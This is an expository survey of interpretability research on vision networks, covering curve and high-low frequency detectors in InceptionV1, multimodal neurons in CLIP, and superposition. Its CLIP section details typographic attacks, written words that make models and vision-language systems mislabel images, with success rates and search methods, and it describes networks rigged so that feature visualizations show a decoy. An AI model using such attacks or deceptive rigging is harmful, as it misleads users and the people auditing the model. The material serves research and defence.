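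"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" offers seven kinds of evidence that a neuron detects curves. Four concern what makes it fire: synthetic pictures optimised to excite it, photographs that excite it, drawn curves, and photographs rotated step by step. The other three come from the weights. The researchers examined how earlier layers produce the neuron's activity and how later layers use it, then tried to reproduce its behaviour with weights they set by hand.

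### What makes neuron 3b:379 fire

The team did its most laborious measurements on a single neuron, number 379 in the layer. Over the ImageNet photographs, its weighted sum averages about −200 before the network replaces negative values with zero, so the neuron fires in only 11 percent of cases. Strong firing is much rarer, with the number of cases falling roughly exponentially as the activation rises.

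Many of the photographs that activate the neuron most strongly show clocks, so it could be mistaken for a clock detector. To learn what it responds to across its whole range, Nick Cammarata, a member of the team, looked at more than 800 image patches without seeing their activations and sorted them by hand into four groups: curves at the neuron's orientation, imperfect curves (too flat, for example, or interrupted by an angle), curves turned more than 45 degrees away, and patches with no curve. The neuron's responses separated the groups well, with strong activations for good curves and the most negative sums for curves turned the wrong way.

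Weak activations were less clear. They are far more common than strong ones, and Cammarata had found no curve in many of the patches that caused them. Counting cases, however, gives a faint response the same importance as a strong one. The team therefore also weighted each activation $a$ by its size, which gives its contribution to the neuron's expected activation:

$$E[a] = \sum_a a\,P(a)$$

Suppose a neuron fires at strength 1 on nine patches and at strength 30 on one other. The strong response is 10 percent of the cases but 77 percent (30/39) of the total activation. Curves and imperfect curves account for 55 percent of the total activation of 3b:379.

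That majority is not large for a neuron with a one-word description. The team attributes much of the remainder to labelling errors. After looking at hundreds of curves, Cammarata was seeing afterimages and could no longer tell faint curves from illusions. As a check, the team multiplied the activations in the layer below by their weights into 3b:379 and made a picture of the result. It showed subtle curves in many patches he had labelled as having none. This check is partly circular because the neurons that feed 3b:379 are mostly line and curve detectors, so a picture made from their contributions will tend to show lines and curves whatever activated them. Having a second person label the same patches would have been more convincing.

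The drawn curves provide better evidence because the team controlled what was in them. The most effective ones raised the activation of 3b:379 up to 24 standard deviations above its average on ImageNet. The neuron responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and changing their colour or brightness made little difference. The team also drew angles to test whether the neuron responded to any shape with the right orientation. An angle activated it when one arm lay along the tangent of the preferred curve, but the response grew as the corner became rounder.

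When the team rotated photographs that excited one detector, its response faded and the response of the next detector in the family rose. The ten detectors' preferred orientations leave two wide gaps in the circle. Neurons that each respond to two different curves partly fill these gaps. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, repeated the drawn-curve test on the same network and used sparse autoencoders to find more curve features in the gaps.

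The drawings also showed that changes in orientation or curvature that a person can barely see moved the neuron's activation by several standard deviations. The team found the same fragility in edge detectors as early as the second layer, and suspected that worse cases exist among pictures that vary in more than two ways. So the description "fires for curves at this orientation" is right about most curves but can be wrong about a particular one, and someone might be able to silence the neuron deliberately while leaving the curve clearly visible.

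Among the seven kinds of evidence, the optimised pictures, known as *feature visualizations*, deserve the least weight. A program starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to raise the neuron's activation. For the curve detectors, it always produces curves, even when it must also make the pictures in a batch differ from one another. Olah and colleagues take this as proof that curves cause the neuron to fire, because the program put everything in the picture there to increase the neuron's activation. The pictures do show that curves are enough to excite the neuron, but they are much weaker evidence about what else might excite it.

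Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* how badly such pictures can mislead. They added units to InceptionV1 so that a unit could respond to feathers in photographs but produce a picture of a donut when visualized. A small added classifier detected the synthetic pictures and switched the unit from one behaviour to the other. They did this to the whole last layer, and the network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent.

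Another experiment used the ordinary InceptionV1, which makes it more relevant here because nobody had tampered with the network that OpenAI studied. It compared how the network processed visualizations for the classes in its last layer with how it processed photographs of the same classes. Through the first two thirds of the layers, a cat visualization and a cat photograph produced activations about as different as those for a cat and an aeroplane. The researchers advise using visualizations for exploring rather than confirming.

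The case for the curve detectors still holds under this advice because photographs, drawings and weights each support it independently. These neurons are also only a few layers from the pixels, so a synthetic picture has fewer unusual ways to activate them. A researcher who names a neuron deep in the network from its visualization alone lacks both safeguards.

### A curve assembled from smaller curves

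Most of the input to the mixed3b curve detectors comes from line detectors and smaller, cruder curve detectors in mixed3a, the layer below. A 5 by 5 grid of weights links each input neuron to each curve detector. Olah and colleagues found that when a mixed3a curve detector and a mixed3b curve detector have the same orientation, the strong positive weights between them lie along a curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. The mixed3b detector thus adds up evidence of short curves at successive points along a longer one.

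A constructed example shows the arithmetic. Let the weights from one early curve detector form an arch:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0.4 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0.4 & 0 & 0.4 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0.4 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0.4\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Let the bias be −1, and let the early detector have activation 1 wherever it finds a piece of curve and 0 elsewhere. If it fires at $n$ of the five weighted positions, the full detector's activation is

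$$a = \max(0,\; 0.4\,n - 1)$$

The right curve matches all five positions and gives 2.0 − 1 = 1.0. A straight line can match at most two, which gives 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so the neuron does not fire. A curve that matches only three gives 0.2, similar to the weak responses to imperfect curves in Cammarata's patches.

The real circuit also contains inhibition. Early detectors for curves that bend the opposite way have negative weights all along the arc. With weights of −0.4 in the example, a curve facing the wrong way would give −2.0 − 1 = −3.0, compared with −0.2 for the straight line. This fits the finding that wrongly turned curves cause the most negative sums. It would also explain why the mixed3b detectors do not respond to curves turned by 180 degrees, although the early detectors in the previous layer respond to them weakly.

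The pattern of weights rotates with the neuron's orientation, so someone who understands one of the ten detectors mostly understands the others. Olah and colleagues call this *equivariance*. Many of the earlier neurons have it too, which makes the description far shorter. Simple edge detectors feed detectors for short line segments, which feed detectors for lines and early curves, which feed the full curve detectors. Each stage contains rotated copies of the same detectors.

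This description simplifies the network in two ways. InceptionV1 first combines the channels of mixed3a into a smaller number and then applies 5 by 5 weights to those, so it doesn't store the 5 by 5 grids in that form. Olah and colleagues got the grids by multiplying the two sets of weights together, which ignores the step in between where the network sets negative values to zero.

The curve explanation also leaves out the long tail of small weights. Because mixed3a has 256 channels, each curve detector has 25 × 256 = 6,400 of these multiplied-out weights, and the explanation covers only the large ones. In the constructed example, 200 extra connections with a weight of 0.01 each would add 2.0 if they were all active together, as much as a perfect curve. Small positive and negative weights ordinarily cancel for the most part. But an image that activated mostly the positive ones could make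 the neuron fire with no curve present, and an image that activated mostly the negative ones could silence it when there was a curve. Someone who read only the large weights could not predict either failure.

The team's most demanding test of its understanding was to rebuild the circuit. In a conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) describes a short Python program they wrote to fill in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in curve detectors. They took the values from their account of the algorithm rather than copying them from InceptionV1. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared the hand-built neurons with the originals in InceptionV1 on drawn curves and found that they approximate the originals across a range of radii and orientations. The rebuilt network has around 50,000 weights and handles colours and textures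 less well than InceptionV1.

The rebuild is good evidence that the team understood the circuit. If they had misread it, weights written from that reading would be unlikely to detect curves, let alone respond to each radius and orientation much as InceptionV1 does. The rebuild shows that the algorithm they describe is *sufficient* for detecting drawn curves, but not that the natural neurons do nothing else. The hand-built version lacks tolerance of colour and texture, which a detector needs most on photographs. Some of the unexplained small weights in InceptionV1 presumably provide that tolerance.

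Olah and colleagues conclude that curves make these neurons fire, that each neuron responds to its own orientation, and that any other causes, which they do not rule out, must be rare or have weaker effects. "Rare" here means rare among ImageNet photographs, which differ from the pictures produced by a dashboard camera at night or a hospital scanner. A developer could rely on the description to explain typical behaviour, but not to guarantee that a given neuron will respond correctly to every curve.

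Even so, the result supplies what QPM and the B-cos networks lack. A person can state a rule that a trained network follows inside its backbone, say which weights implement it, and predict the response to a curve nobody has drawn yet. Others can check the prediction if they have the same weights. (Gorton found that a widely used copy of InceptionV1 differed slightly from the original in one normalisation step, enough to change its behaviour significantly.)

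### Circuits for texture, dogs and cars

People expected to find curve detectors, so they are an easy test in that respect. A method that could only confirm expected features would be of little use for finding faults. High-low frequency detectors are a better test because nobody had predicted them. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), by the same team, describes fifteen neurons in mixed3a that respond when one side of their receptive field contains fine detail and the other side is smooth or blurred, such as a hummingbird's head feathers against an out-of-focus background.

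The mechanism is visible in the weights. The neurons feeding these detectors fall into two clusters, one for fine patterns and one for coarse patterns, and all fifteen detectors use both. The arrangement differs between detectors, but in each one, fine patterns excite the detector on one side and inhibit it on the other, while coarse patterns do the opposite. The team's tests with artificial patterns confirmed that the clusters respond to how fine a pattern is and largely not to its orientation. In the next layer, the detectors mainly support neurons that respond to the boundaries of objects. The detectors themselves also fire at a watermark's text and where a music player's brushed metal meets its screen, so they are not boundary detectors.

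Higher in the network, Olah and colleagues traced a circuit for dog heads through four layers. The network has separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right, rather than responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. The pathways inhibit each other at each step and then join in neurons that respond to both directions. Some connections also bypass the two pathways. Olah reported in the talk that when the team removed the neuron for right-facing heads with necks, the network misclassified animals facing right. This experiment comes closer to assurance than most of the work on curves because it connects a circuit to the labels the network assigns. Someone who had read the weights could have predicted which images the network would misclassify after the edit.

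The car neuron in layer mixed4c responds to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs, although one would expect a more refined car detector there. Olah and colleagues call this *superposition* and suggest that it saves neurons, since a later layer can separate the two signals as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. Superposition is a serious obstacle to reading weights, because if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

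Neurons become harder to name in mixed4a, even without superposition. Neuron 406 looks like a detector of upward-facing curves, with puzzling responses at two other angles. In photographs, it fires for the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle, so "tilted circle" describes it better. The team treats this as a judgement call because the network is moving from abstract shapes to objects in that layer.

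### Whether other networks learn the same detectors

Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully, including AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, which have quite different designs. They also saw familiar early features in models trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes, instead of ImageNet. They call this evidence anecdotal. Neurons in two networks may respond to most of the same pictures for different reasons, as a fur detector and a dog detector would, so establishing universality also requires showing that the weights match.

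The evidence is better for high-low frequency detectors. The team found families of them in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29 and 33 percent of the way through the network. They also analysed the weights in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50 and found the same two components, one for fine patterns and one for coarse ones, in the same opposed arrangement. The team planned a third article comparing curve detectors across models, but Distill's list of the series contains only the articles on behaviour and on the circuit.

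Other researchers have since found related structures. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) examines a neuron that responds to arcs at several rotations. It separates the neuron into subcircuits with different weights for different rotations, while small and large arcs at the same rotation share a subcircuit. This resembles InceptionV1, which has separate curve detectors for each orientation that tolerate differences in size. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports a circuit from lines to curves in a transformer.

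Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, found an arrangement for size somewhat like the one for dog heads. ResNet18 adds each block's input to the block's own output. In some channels, the input responds to a small version of a feature and the output to a larger one, so their sum responds to both. About 18 percent of the channels met Longon's criteria in each of two blocks, and far fewer or none did in the others. Ablating these channels reduced accuracy on enlarged pictures slightly more than ablating random channels did, and Longon calls the findings tentative. Longon notes that researchers have hardly explored such circuits outside InceptionV1.

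*Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018) provides counterevidence by comparing VGG-19 with ResNet-50, two networks trained on ImageNet with similar accuracy. Many early neurons in VGG-19 tolerate small shifts of the pattern they respond to, but far fewer in ResNet-50 do. Both networks can still have curve detectors, since a few features can be universal without whole layers matching. But a catalogue of features made for one network will probably cover only part of another, and someone would have to check which part.

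Neuroscientists had suggested to the OpenAI team that high-low frequency detectors might also exist in brains. Olah and colleagues wrote that finding a biological feature first predicted from an artificial network would be extremely strong evidence for universality. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) found something similar in mice, as they report in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. They recorded neurons while the animals looked at photographs, trained a network to predict the responses, and used it to design pictures that should excite particular neurons. When the mice saw these pictures, the neurons responded about 75 percent as strongly as they did to their single best picture.

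For many neurons, one part of the designed picture contained a texture, usually of higher frequency, that could shift without weakening the response, and the other part contained a fixed, coarser pattern. Ding and colleagues suggest that such neurons help find object boundaries, which is the main use of high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1. The match is incomplete because the mouse neurons require a particular pattern in the coarse half, while the artificial detectors respond to coarse patterns much more generally.

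### Months of work on ten neurons

The OpenAI team expected the curve family to take a week, but it took months. They defend the effort by saying that they understood the basics at first glance and spent the remaining months on detail that most purposes don't require. They argue that a visualization and a page of example photographs usually reveal a neuron's main function within seconds.

Assurance does require close study, because a glance would not have revealed the fragility, the gaps between orientations or the 45 percent of expected activation that the labels left unexplained. A glance also can't reveal a rare second cause of firing, which is where a fault is most likely to go unnoticed. If every ten neurons took three months, InceptionV1's 10,000 would take 250 years. Symmetries between neurons and better tools would reduce that figure, but it assumes that later layers are no harder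 to study than mixed3b, and the car circuit suggests they are harder.

In the 2020 talk, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons quite well, with coverage of around 80 percent in the early layers. Few of the 3,000 can have been studied as closely as 3b:379. InceptionV1 is small by current standards, and *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) calls such manual analysis impractical for large models. Olah told the same audience that nobody fully understood any non-trivial neural network, and challenged researchers to fully understand one. InceptionV1 was the obvious candidate, though he left open how to define success.

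## Multimodal neurons in CLIP and the text attacks they explain

OpenAI announced CLIP in January 2021. It learned from image captions that mention celebrities, cities, moods and brands as well as objects. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined CLIP's image encoder and found *multimodal neurons*, which respond to the same idea whether it appears in a photograph, a drawing or writing. For example, a Spider-Man neuron fires for the character in costume, comic-book drawings of him, spiders and the written word "spider".

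The term "multimodal neuron" comes from neuroscience. In 2005, researchers reported a neuron in a human brain that responded to photographs of Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name. The InceptionV1 person detector that Goh and colleagues chose for comparison responds to photographed faces but not significantly to drawings or text.

### Naming a neuron that responds to an idea

The team mostly studied RN50x4, a ResNet-50 scaled up fourfold, whose last convolutional layer has 2,560 neurons. The same laboratory had traced every connection by hand for curves, but these neurons are too far from the pixels for that. The evidence for their names therefore comes from what makes them fire and how later steps use them, rather than from the weights that feed them.

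For each neuron, the researchers examined the photographs that activated it most, feature visualizations, and the English words that activated it most when printed as images. Ordinary feature visualization works badly when a neuron has several kinds of trigger, because the program draws them on top of one another or draws only one. The team therefore trained a small classifier to recognise a theme, such as faces or text, from the network's early layers, and made the program match the theme as well as activate the neuron. Because the researchers choose the theme, a visualization full of letters shows which letters activate the neuron most, but not whether it responds strongly to text. The printed words are better evidence because they are real inputs that nobody optimised.

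In a sample of 50 neurons, the team judged 76 percent (±12 points) interpretable and 18 percent polysemantic with recognisable parts. They could not interpret the other 6 percent.

The team studied a few neurons more closely, including one that responds to Donald Trump. They collected about 650 pictures that excited or inhibited this neuron to different degrees and sorted them by hand. More than 90 percent of the pictures that drove it above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. Pictures of Mike Pence excited it more weakly. These figures measure how reliably a strong activation indicates a picture related to Trump, but not how many pictures of Trump fail to activate the neuron.

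The same procedure changed the description of a neuron for East Africa. Its strongest activations come from flags, country names and other national symbols. Its medium activations, which are far more common, seem to depend mostly on the ethnicity of the people in the picture.

### How the neurons add up to a label

Goh and colleagues trained a sparse linear probe, a linear classifier that may use only a few neurons, to see how CLIP's neurons could identify ImageNet classes. The probe uses three neurons per class on average, and its five highest-scoring labels include the correct one for 56.4 percent of images. This accuracy is poor by current standards but high for so few neurons. Many of the neurons support groups of classes. For instance, a dog neuron supports both "Siberian husky" and "border collie".

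CLIP can also classify without a probe, by comparing the picture with labels written as text. If $x$ holds the image neurons' activations and $t$ is the text encoder's vector, the score is roughly

$$\text{score} = \frac{x^{\top} W t}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}$$

where $W$ is a fixed matrix. Choosing a text fixes $Wt$, which is a list of weights, one for each image neuron. The researchers used these lists to work out how CLIP recognises emotions that have no neuron of their own. "Jealous" draws on a neuron for success and one for grumpiness, while "bored" combines relaxation with grumpiness.

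The formula ignores the step in which CLIP weights each part of the picture. As a check, the team ran CLIP on a blank picture, manually raised the activation of the top neuron for each emotion, and confirmed that the score for the matching word went up. This shows that the neurons can affect the score, but a blank picture is the easiest case because no other neurons interfere.

### Turning a dog into a piggy bank

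OpenAI reported that a finance neuron in RN50x4 fires for both piggy banks and the text "$$$". It also reported that writing dollar signs on a picture of a dog could make the model label the picture "piggy bank".

A hypothetical example shows why the dog does not prevent this. Suppose a photograph of a chihuahua gives "chihuahua" a score of 6, and the finance neuron has a weight of 3 for "piggy bank". On the plain photograph, the neuron is inactive and adds nothing to the "piggy bank" score. If written dollar signs raise its activation to 2.5, "piggy bank" scores 7.5 and becomes the top label, even though every neuron that detects the dog is as active as before. The same activation adds the same amount to the score whether an object or writing caused it.

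Goh and colleagues call this a *typographic attack*. To measure how often it works, they printed the same text at eight fixed places on each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures. They counted an attack as successful if the target class became the model's top prediction. Without added text, the model classified 74.2 percent of the pictures correctly.

| Text added | Target class | Pixels changed | Success | How the team found the text |
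|---|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% | Inspecting neurons |
| "shark" | Great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% | Searching class names |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% | Inspecting neurons |
| Three dollar signs | Piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% | Inspecting neurons |

The best attack they found succeeded 97 percent of the time. Handwritten labels stuck on real objects often worked too.

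Studying the neurons led to attack texts, such as "meow" and a row of dollar signs, that a search through class names could not have found because they are not class names. But that search required no knowledge of neurons, and it found other attack texts, including "rifle", "pizza" and "iPod".

Researchers probably noticed that CLIP reads text before they analyzed its neurons. In their notes on author contributions, Goh and colleagues credit Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first noticing that it was learning to read. Radford proposed the attacks after the discovery that CLIP was using text to classify pictures. The notes give no dates, so the neuron analysis may have contributed to that discovery. Even without it, a developer who knew that CLIP could read might have exposed the weakness with a few handwritten sticky notes. Studying the neurons helped researchers explain the weakness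 and choose which words to write.

Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues (2022) cast doubt on part of the explanation in *Language-biased image classification*. They placed each of 150 words on each of 274 pictures and tested a transformer version of CLIP on the results. When the words belonged to the same set of categories as the possible labels, the added word changed the model's answer in 74 percent of cases for specific categories and 93 percent for broad ones. In people, a word interferes more with naming a picture when its meaning is close to the picture's. CLIP did not show this pattern, and a comparison of its internal activations suggested that it represents written words separately from pictures of the same things.

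The lack of an effect from meaning is compatible with the finance neuron, which can override the evidence for a dog whether or not dogs are related to money. The separate representations of text and images are harder to reconcile with multimodal neurons. However, the last layer could contain a few shared neurons even if CLIP mostly represents text separately, and the two teams' main results come from different versions of CLIP.

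### What the neurons exposed and what they missed

Inspecting neurons also revealed associations that an accuracy test would not have shown. OpenAI listed a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism, an "immigration" neuron that responds to Latin America, and a neuron that fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas.

Goh and colleagues checked one of these associations across the whole layer. They recorded the layer's activations for images of printed words, then subtracted the average over 10,000 words to remove what all images of black text on white share. They then measured how similar the resulting patterns were, with 1 meaning identical and 0 unrelated. "Terrorist" and "Muslims" scored 0.52, the highest value they found for "terrorist" with any word that didn't contain "terror". The weights for the emotion "pressured" included a neuron for Asian culture, and those for "confident"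 included one for overweight people.

These findings identify biases worth testing for, but they don't show how often a bias changes the model's answers in practice. The team also points out that a neuron for a sensitive topic doesn't necessarily make a model prejudiced. A neuron that detects hate speech might help match a hateful picture with a caption that condemns it. The emotion weights come closest to showing harm, because they connect the association to the score for a word.

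Inspection also failed to explain CLIP's ability to recognise many places. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the 2021 paper that introduced CLIP, describes how its developers noticed this ability during development. When the neuron researchers tested the model on their own photographs, it could often recognise San Francisco, and sometimes the neighbourhood. Yet they found no San Francisco neuron, and the city did not break down into parts such as "California" and "city". They suspected that the information lies in a direction across many neurons.

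Most of the people CLIP recognises also have no neuron of their own. A list of neurons can therefore show that a model represents something, but not that it doesn't. For example, a company could not use such a list to support a promise that its model cannot tell where a photograph was taken.

### Switching off the heads that carry text

Goh and colleagues explained the attacks but didn't offer a fix. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues built one in *Dyslexify* (2025, published at ICLR 2026) by locating the attention heads that carry information about text. They used five OpenCLIP vision transformers, from ViT-B to the much larger ViT-bigG.

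The extra vector determines the label. The researchers trained simple classifiers to identify, from its value after each layer, the object in the picture and the word written on it. Information about the object built up gradually. Information about the word was scarce in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half, and the increases came from attention heads, not MLPs.

To find the responsible heads, the team added text near the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured where each head looked. If $A_t(x)$ is the attention that the extra vector pays to tile $t$ of picture $x$ through a given head, the head's score is

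$$T = \sum_{x} \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{text}} A_t(x)}{\sum_{t} A_t(x)}$$

which adds up, over all the pictures, the share of attention that falls on the text. A few heads scored far above the rest, all of them in the second half of the network.

A head that attends to text does not necessarily cause the errors, so Dyslexify tests the candidates one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring. It sets the head's contribution to the extra vector to zero and measures accuracy on ordinary pictures and on pictures with misleading words. If accuracy on the latter improves, the head stays off; otherwise the procedure skips it. Testing stops when ordinary accuracy would fall by a full point, or after ten skipped heads in a row. Dyslexify switches off 8 of ViT-B's 144 heads, and at most 29 in any of the models.

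In a further experiment, the researchers changed how each of these heads divides the extra vector's attention between that vector itself and the tiles. Moving attention away from the tiles made the attacks less effective, and moving it back made them more effective. The highest-scoring head in ViT-B also became more active on some unaltered photographs, many of which contained watermarks or copyright notices. Its label therefore also holds for text that the researchers had not added.

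Dyslexify recovers much of the accuracy lost to misleading text, but not all of it. On ImageNet-100, a selection of 100 ImageNet classes, misleading words added to the pictures cut ViT-B's accuracy from 74.4 to 46.9 percent, and Dyslexify raised it to 66.8 percent. On the untouched pictures, ViT-B's accuracy rose slightly, to 75.0 percent, and the other four models lost less than a point. On three collections of photographs with handwritten notes, the gains ranged from 9 to 31 points.

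The team also tested a CLIP model for skin lesions. Adding misleading text lowered its accuracy on one melanoma dataset from 84.1 to 62.1 percent, and Dyslexify brought it back to 81.4 percent.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026, *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*) measured how often such models answer with the written word. They chose the heads by a different score and stopped those heads from attending to the tiles. On RTA-100, a set of 1,000 photographs with handwritten notes, this lowered the rate from 31–46 percent, depending on the model, to 13–23 percent.

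The heads must therefore be an important route for text but not the only one. Reading tests on the Dyslexify models support this. ViT-B's accuracy in picking the right word from a short list fell from 55.5 to 25.0 percent, but ViT-bigG still scored 54.5 percent, down from 74.8. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge that because the treated models read less well, they are unsuitable for any task that depends on signs or labels.

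### Defences that ignore the mechanism

Defense-Prefix, from 2023, leaves the image encoder unchanged and learns a special token to put before each class name. Hufe and colleagues compared it with Dyslexify on ViT-L, and neither was clearly more accurate. Dyslexify scored 8.8 and 4.5 points higher on two of the three handwritten datasets, but 22 points lower on the third. Dyslexify is more practical for the larger models, because Defense-Prefix needs training and ran out of memory on them.

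A much simpler defence beat Dyslexify. At a reviewer's suggestion, Hufe and colleagues ran an ordinary text detector on each picture and blurred any text it found. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-100, and the last four columns are for attacked pictures.

| Model | No text added | Attacked, no defence | Dyslexify | Blurred text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 74.4 | 46.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 | 67.9 |
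| ViT-L | 79.8 | 51.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 | 74.3 |
| ViT-H | 83.7 | 54.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| ViT-G | 83.2 | 46.7 | 68.8 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| ViT-bigG | 85.1 | 61.9 | 78.6 | 80.8 | 80.5 |

Blurring outperformed Dyslexify on all five models, by 4.4 points on average, and changed accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than 0.3 points. Combining the two methods gave almost no further improvement. Hufe and colleagues reply that blurring requires an extra step for every picture and reveals nothing about the model. The extra step matters to someone who processes millions of images. Researchers care about learning how the model works, but a hospital that wants correct diagnoses would choose blurring. The comparison covers only computer-printed text, and a detector might miss handwriting that CLIP can still read.

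Knowing the mechanism has also been of limited use in larger systems. *SCAM* (2025), a benchmark with handwritten attack words, reports that models such as LLaVA, which pass a vision encoder's output to a language model, inherit the encoder's weakness. It also reports that a larger language model reduces this weakness. These systems generally use the vectors of all the tiles, while Dyslexify protects only the extra vector. Liu and colleagues therefore switched off the text heads for every tile in seven such systems, but accuracy on attacked pictures improved by at most 1.7 points.

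*QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) protects such systems without access to their weights. The method replaces suspicious text in the picture with an irrelevant word, repeats this with a different word, and changes the model's answer only if both edited pictures lead to the same new answer. It corrected 68 to 75 percent of the errors that attacks had caused in four vision-language models, including GPT-4.1-mini, which is available only through OpenAI's servers. On the same pictures, Dyslexify corrected 58 percent of such errors in a CLIP model, though the comparison is loose because the models differ. Dyslexify also requires access to the weights, so a customer without it could not use that method. In one of the four models, QuISE preserved about 80 percent of the score on questions that require reading.

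The best argument for using the mechanism comes from a later paper by the group that tested the seven systems. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, first record how strongly each text head normally contributes on pictures without text. They then switch a head off only when its contribution $\varphi$ is unusually large:

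$$\frac{\varphi - \mu}{\sigma} > \theta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the head's usual average and spread, and $\theta$ is a threshold. The largest loss on ordinary pictures, 2.9 points in ViT-bigG, shrank to 0.4, and most of the protection remained. The head acts as both the alarm and the switch, which is possible only because someone knows what it does. On average over five models, the versions that always switch the heads off scored higher than Defense-Prefix on all four attack collections. The paper doesn't compare them with blurring.

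None of these defences is guaranteed to work against an attacker who knows about it. Hufe and colleagues did not test Dyslexify against such an attacker, arguing that written text does not allow the gradient-based optimisation that these tests normally use. But an attacker does not need gradients. In 2021, trying out class names was enough to find effective words, and anyone with a copy of the defended model could try words, fonts and positions in the same way.

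## Mixed neurons and how sparse autoencoders separate them

Curve detectors are well suited to being studied one neuron at a time because a single phrase describes most of what each one does. This is not true of neuron 4e:55, in the seventh of InceptionV1's nine main blocks, which responds to both cats and cars. Olah and colleagues report that visualizations of the neuron show cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. They found no feature common to all three, although headlights look a little like eyes.

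Knowing all three meanings doesn't make the neuron's weights readable, because each weight covers every pairing of this neuron's meanings with the next neuron's (25 pairings if both have five). Suppose 4e:55 has a weight of 0.8 into a later neuron that responds to cats and lorries. That weight may serve to make cat faces count as evidence for cats, or car fronts count as evidence for lorries. If it serves only the first purpose, other weights must cancel the effect of car fronts, and a researcher has to look for them on neurons that also have several meanings. Olah and colleagues hoped someone could "unfold" a network into features with one meaning each.

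### Three features in two neurons

Superposition, their explanation for mixed neurons, rests on a fact of geometry. A layer with $n$ neurons has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but for a vast number that are almost at right angles. The smallest example has two neurons and three features, say dog, car and cup, with directions 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1=(1,\,0),\qquad d_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad d_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

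If the features have strengths $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$, the two neurons hold $x=f_1d_1+f_2d_2+f_3d_3$. (Activations can be negative here, as in a transformer's residual stream.) A later layer reads a feature by multiplying $x$ with its direction. Since the cosine of 120 degrees is −½, the reading for "dog" is

$$d_1\cdot x = f_1-\tfrac12 f_2-\tfrac12 f_3$$

The last two terms are interference. When a picture contains only a car, the later layer gets 1 for "car" and −0.5 for the other two. It replaces negative values with zero, which removes the interference and recovers the car exactly. When a dog and a car appear together, $x$ is (0.5, 0.87), and the layer gets 0.5 for each, half the true strength. When all three appear, their directions cancel and $x$ is zero, so the layer can't recover any of them.

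Suppose each of the three features appears independently in 1 percent of pictures. About 3 percent of pictures then contain at least one of them, and only one in a hundred of those contains two or more. The network can therefore represent a third feature with very little added error, which is why training can favour this arrangement. But a test set will contain few of the pictures on which the network fails, such as one of a dog sitting in a car.

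The individual neurons are hard to name. The second one's value is $0.87\,(f_2-f_3)$, so it goes up for cars and down for cups. Each of the three features is clear along its own direction, but we can't find them by looking at one neuron at a time.

### Larger models do not have clearer neurons

If a shortage of neurons causes superposition, larger models might need less of it and have neurons that are easier to understand. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this on 767 neurons from nine models, ranging in size from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some models were trained on about a million ImageNet images and others on 400 million captioned images.

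More than 1,900 people recruited online gave over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed all quality checks. In each trial, a participant saw nine pictures that excited a neuron strongly and nine that excited it least. Between them were two new photographs, one from each extreme, and the participant had to choose the one that excited the neuron more. About 30 people judged each neuron. Guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time.

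Participants shown photographs as examples chose correctly about 80 percent of the time for every model. The models' ImageNet accuracy ranged from roughly 60 to 85 percent, but their neurons were about equally easy to understand. Neurons in ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, the newest designs, were slightly harder to understand than those in InceptionV1. More training data didn't help on average either, though in the two CLIP models it seemed to make later layers clearer and earlier ones less clear.

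Someone who knew the answer only 60 percent of the time and guessed otherwise would score 80 percent. The test was also as easy as possible, because the two new photographs came from the ends of the neuron's activation range. The researchers repeated it on two models, ResNet-50 and its CLIP counterpart, using photographs around the 99th percentile of activation. Scores fell sharply, even though these photographs still excite the neuron more than almost all others do. They fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles, and neurons that had been easy in the first test were not reliably easy in the later ones.

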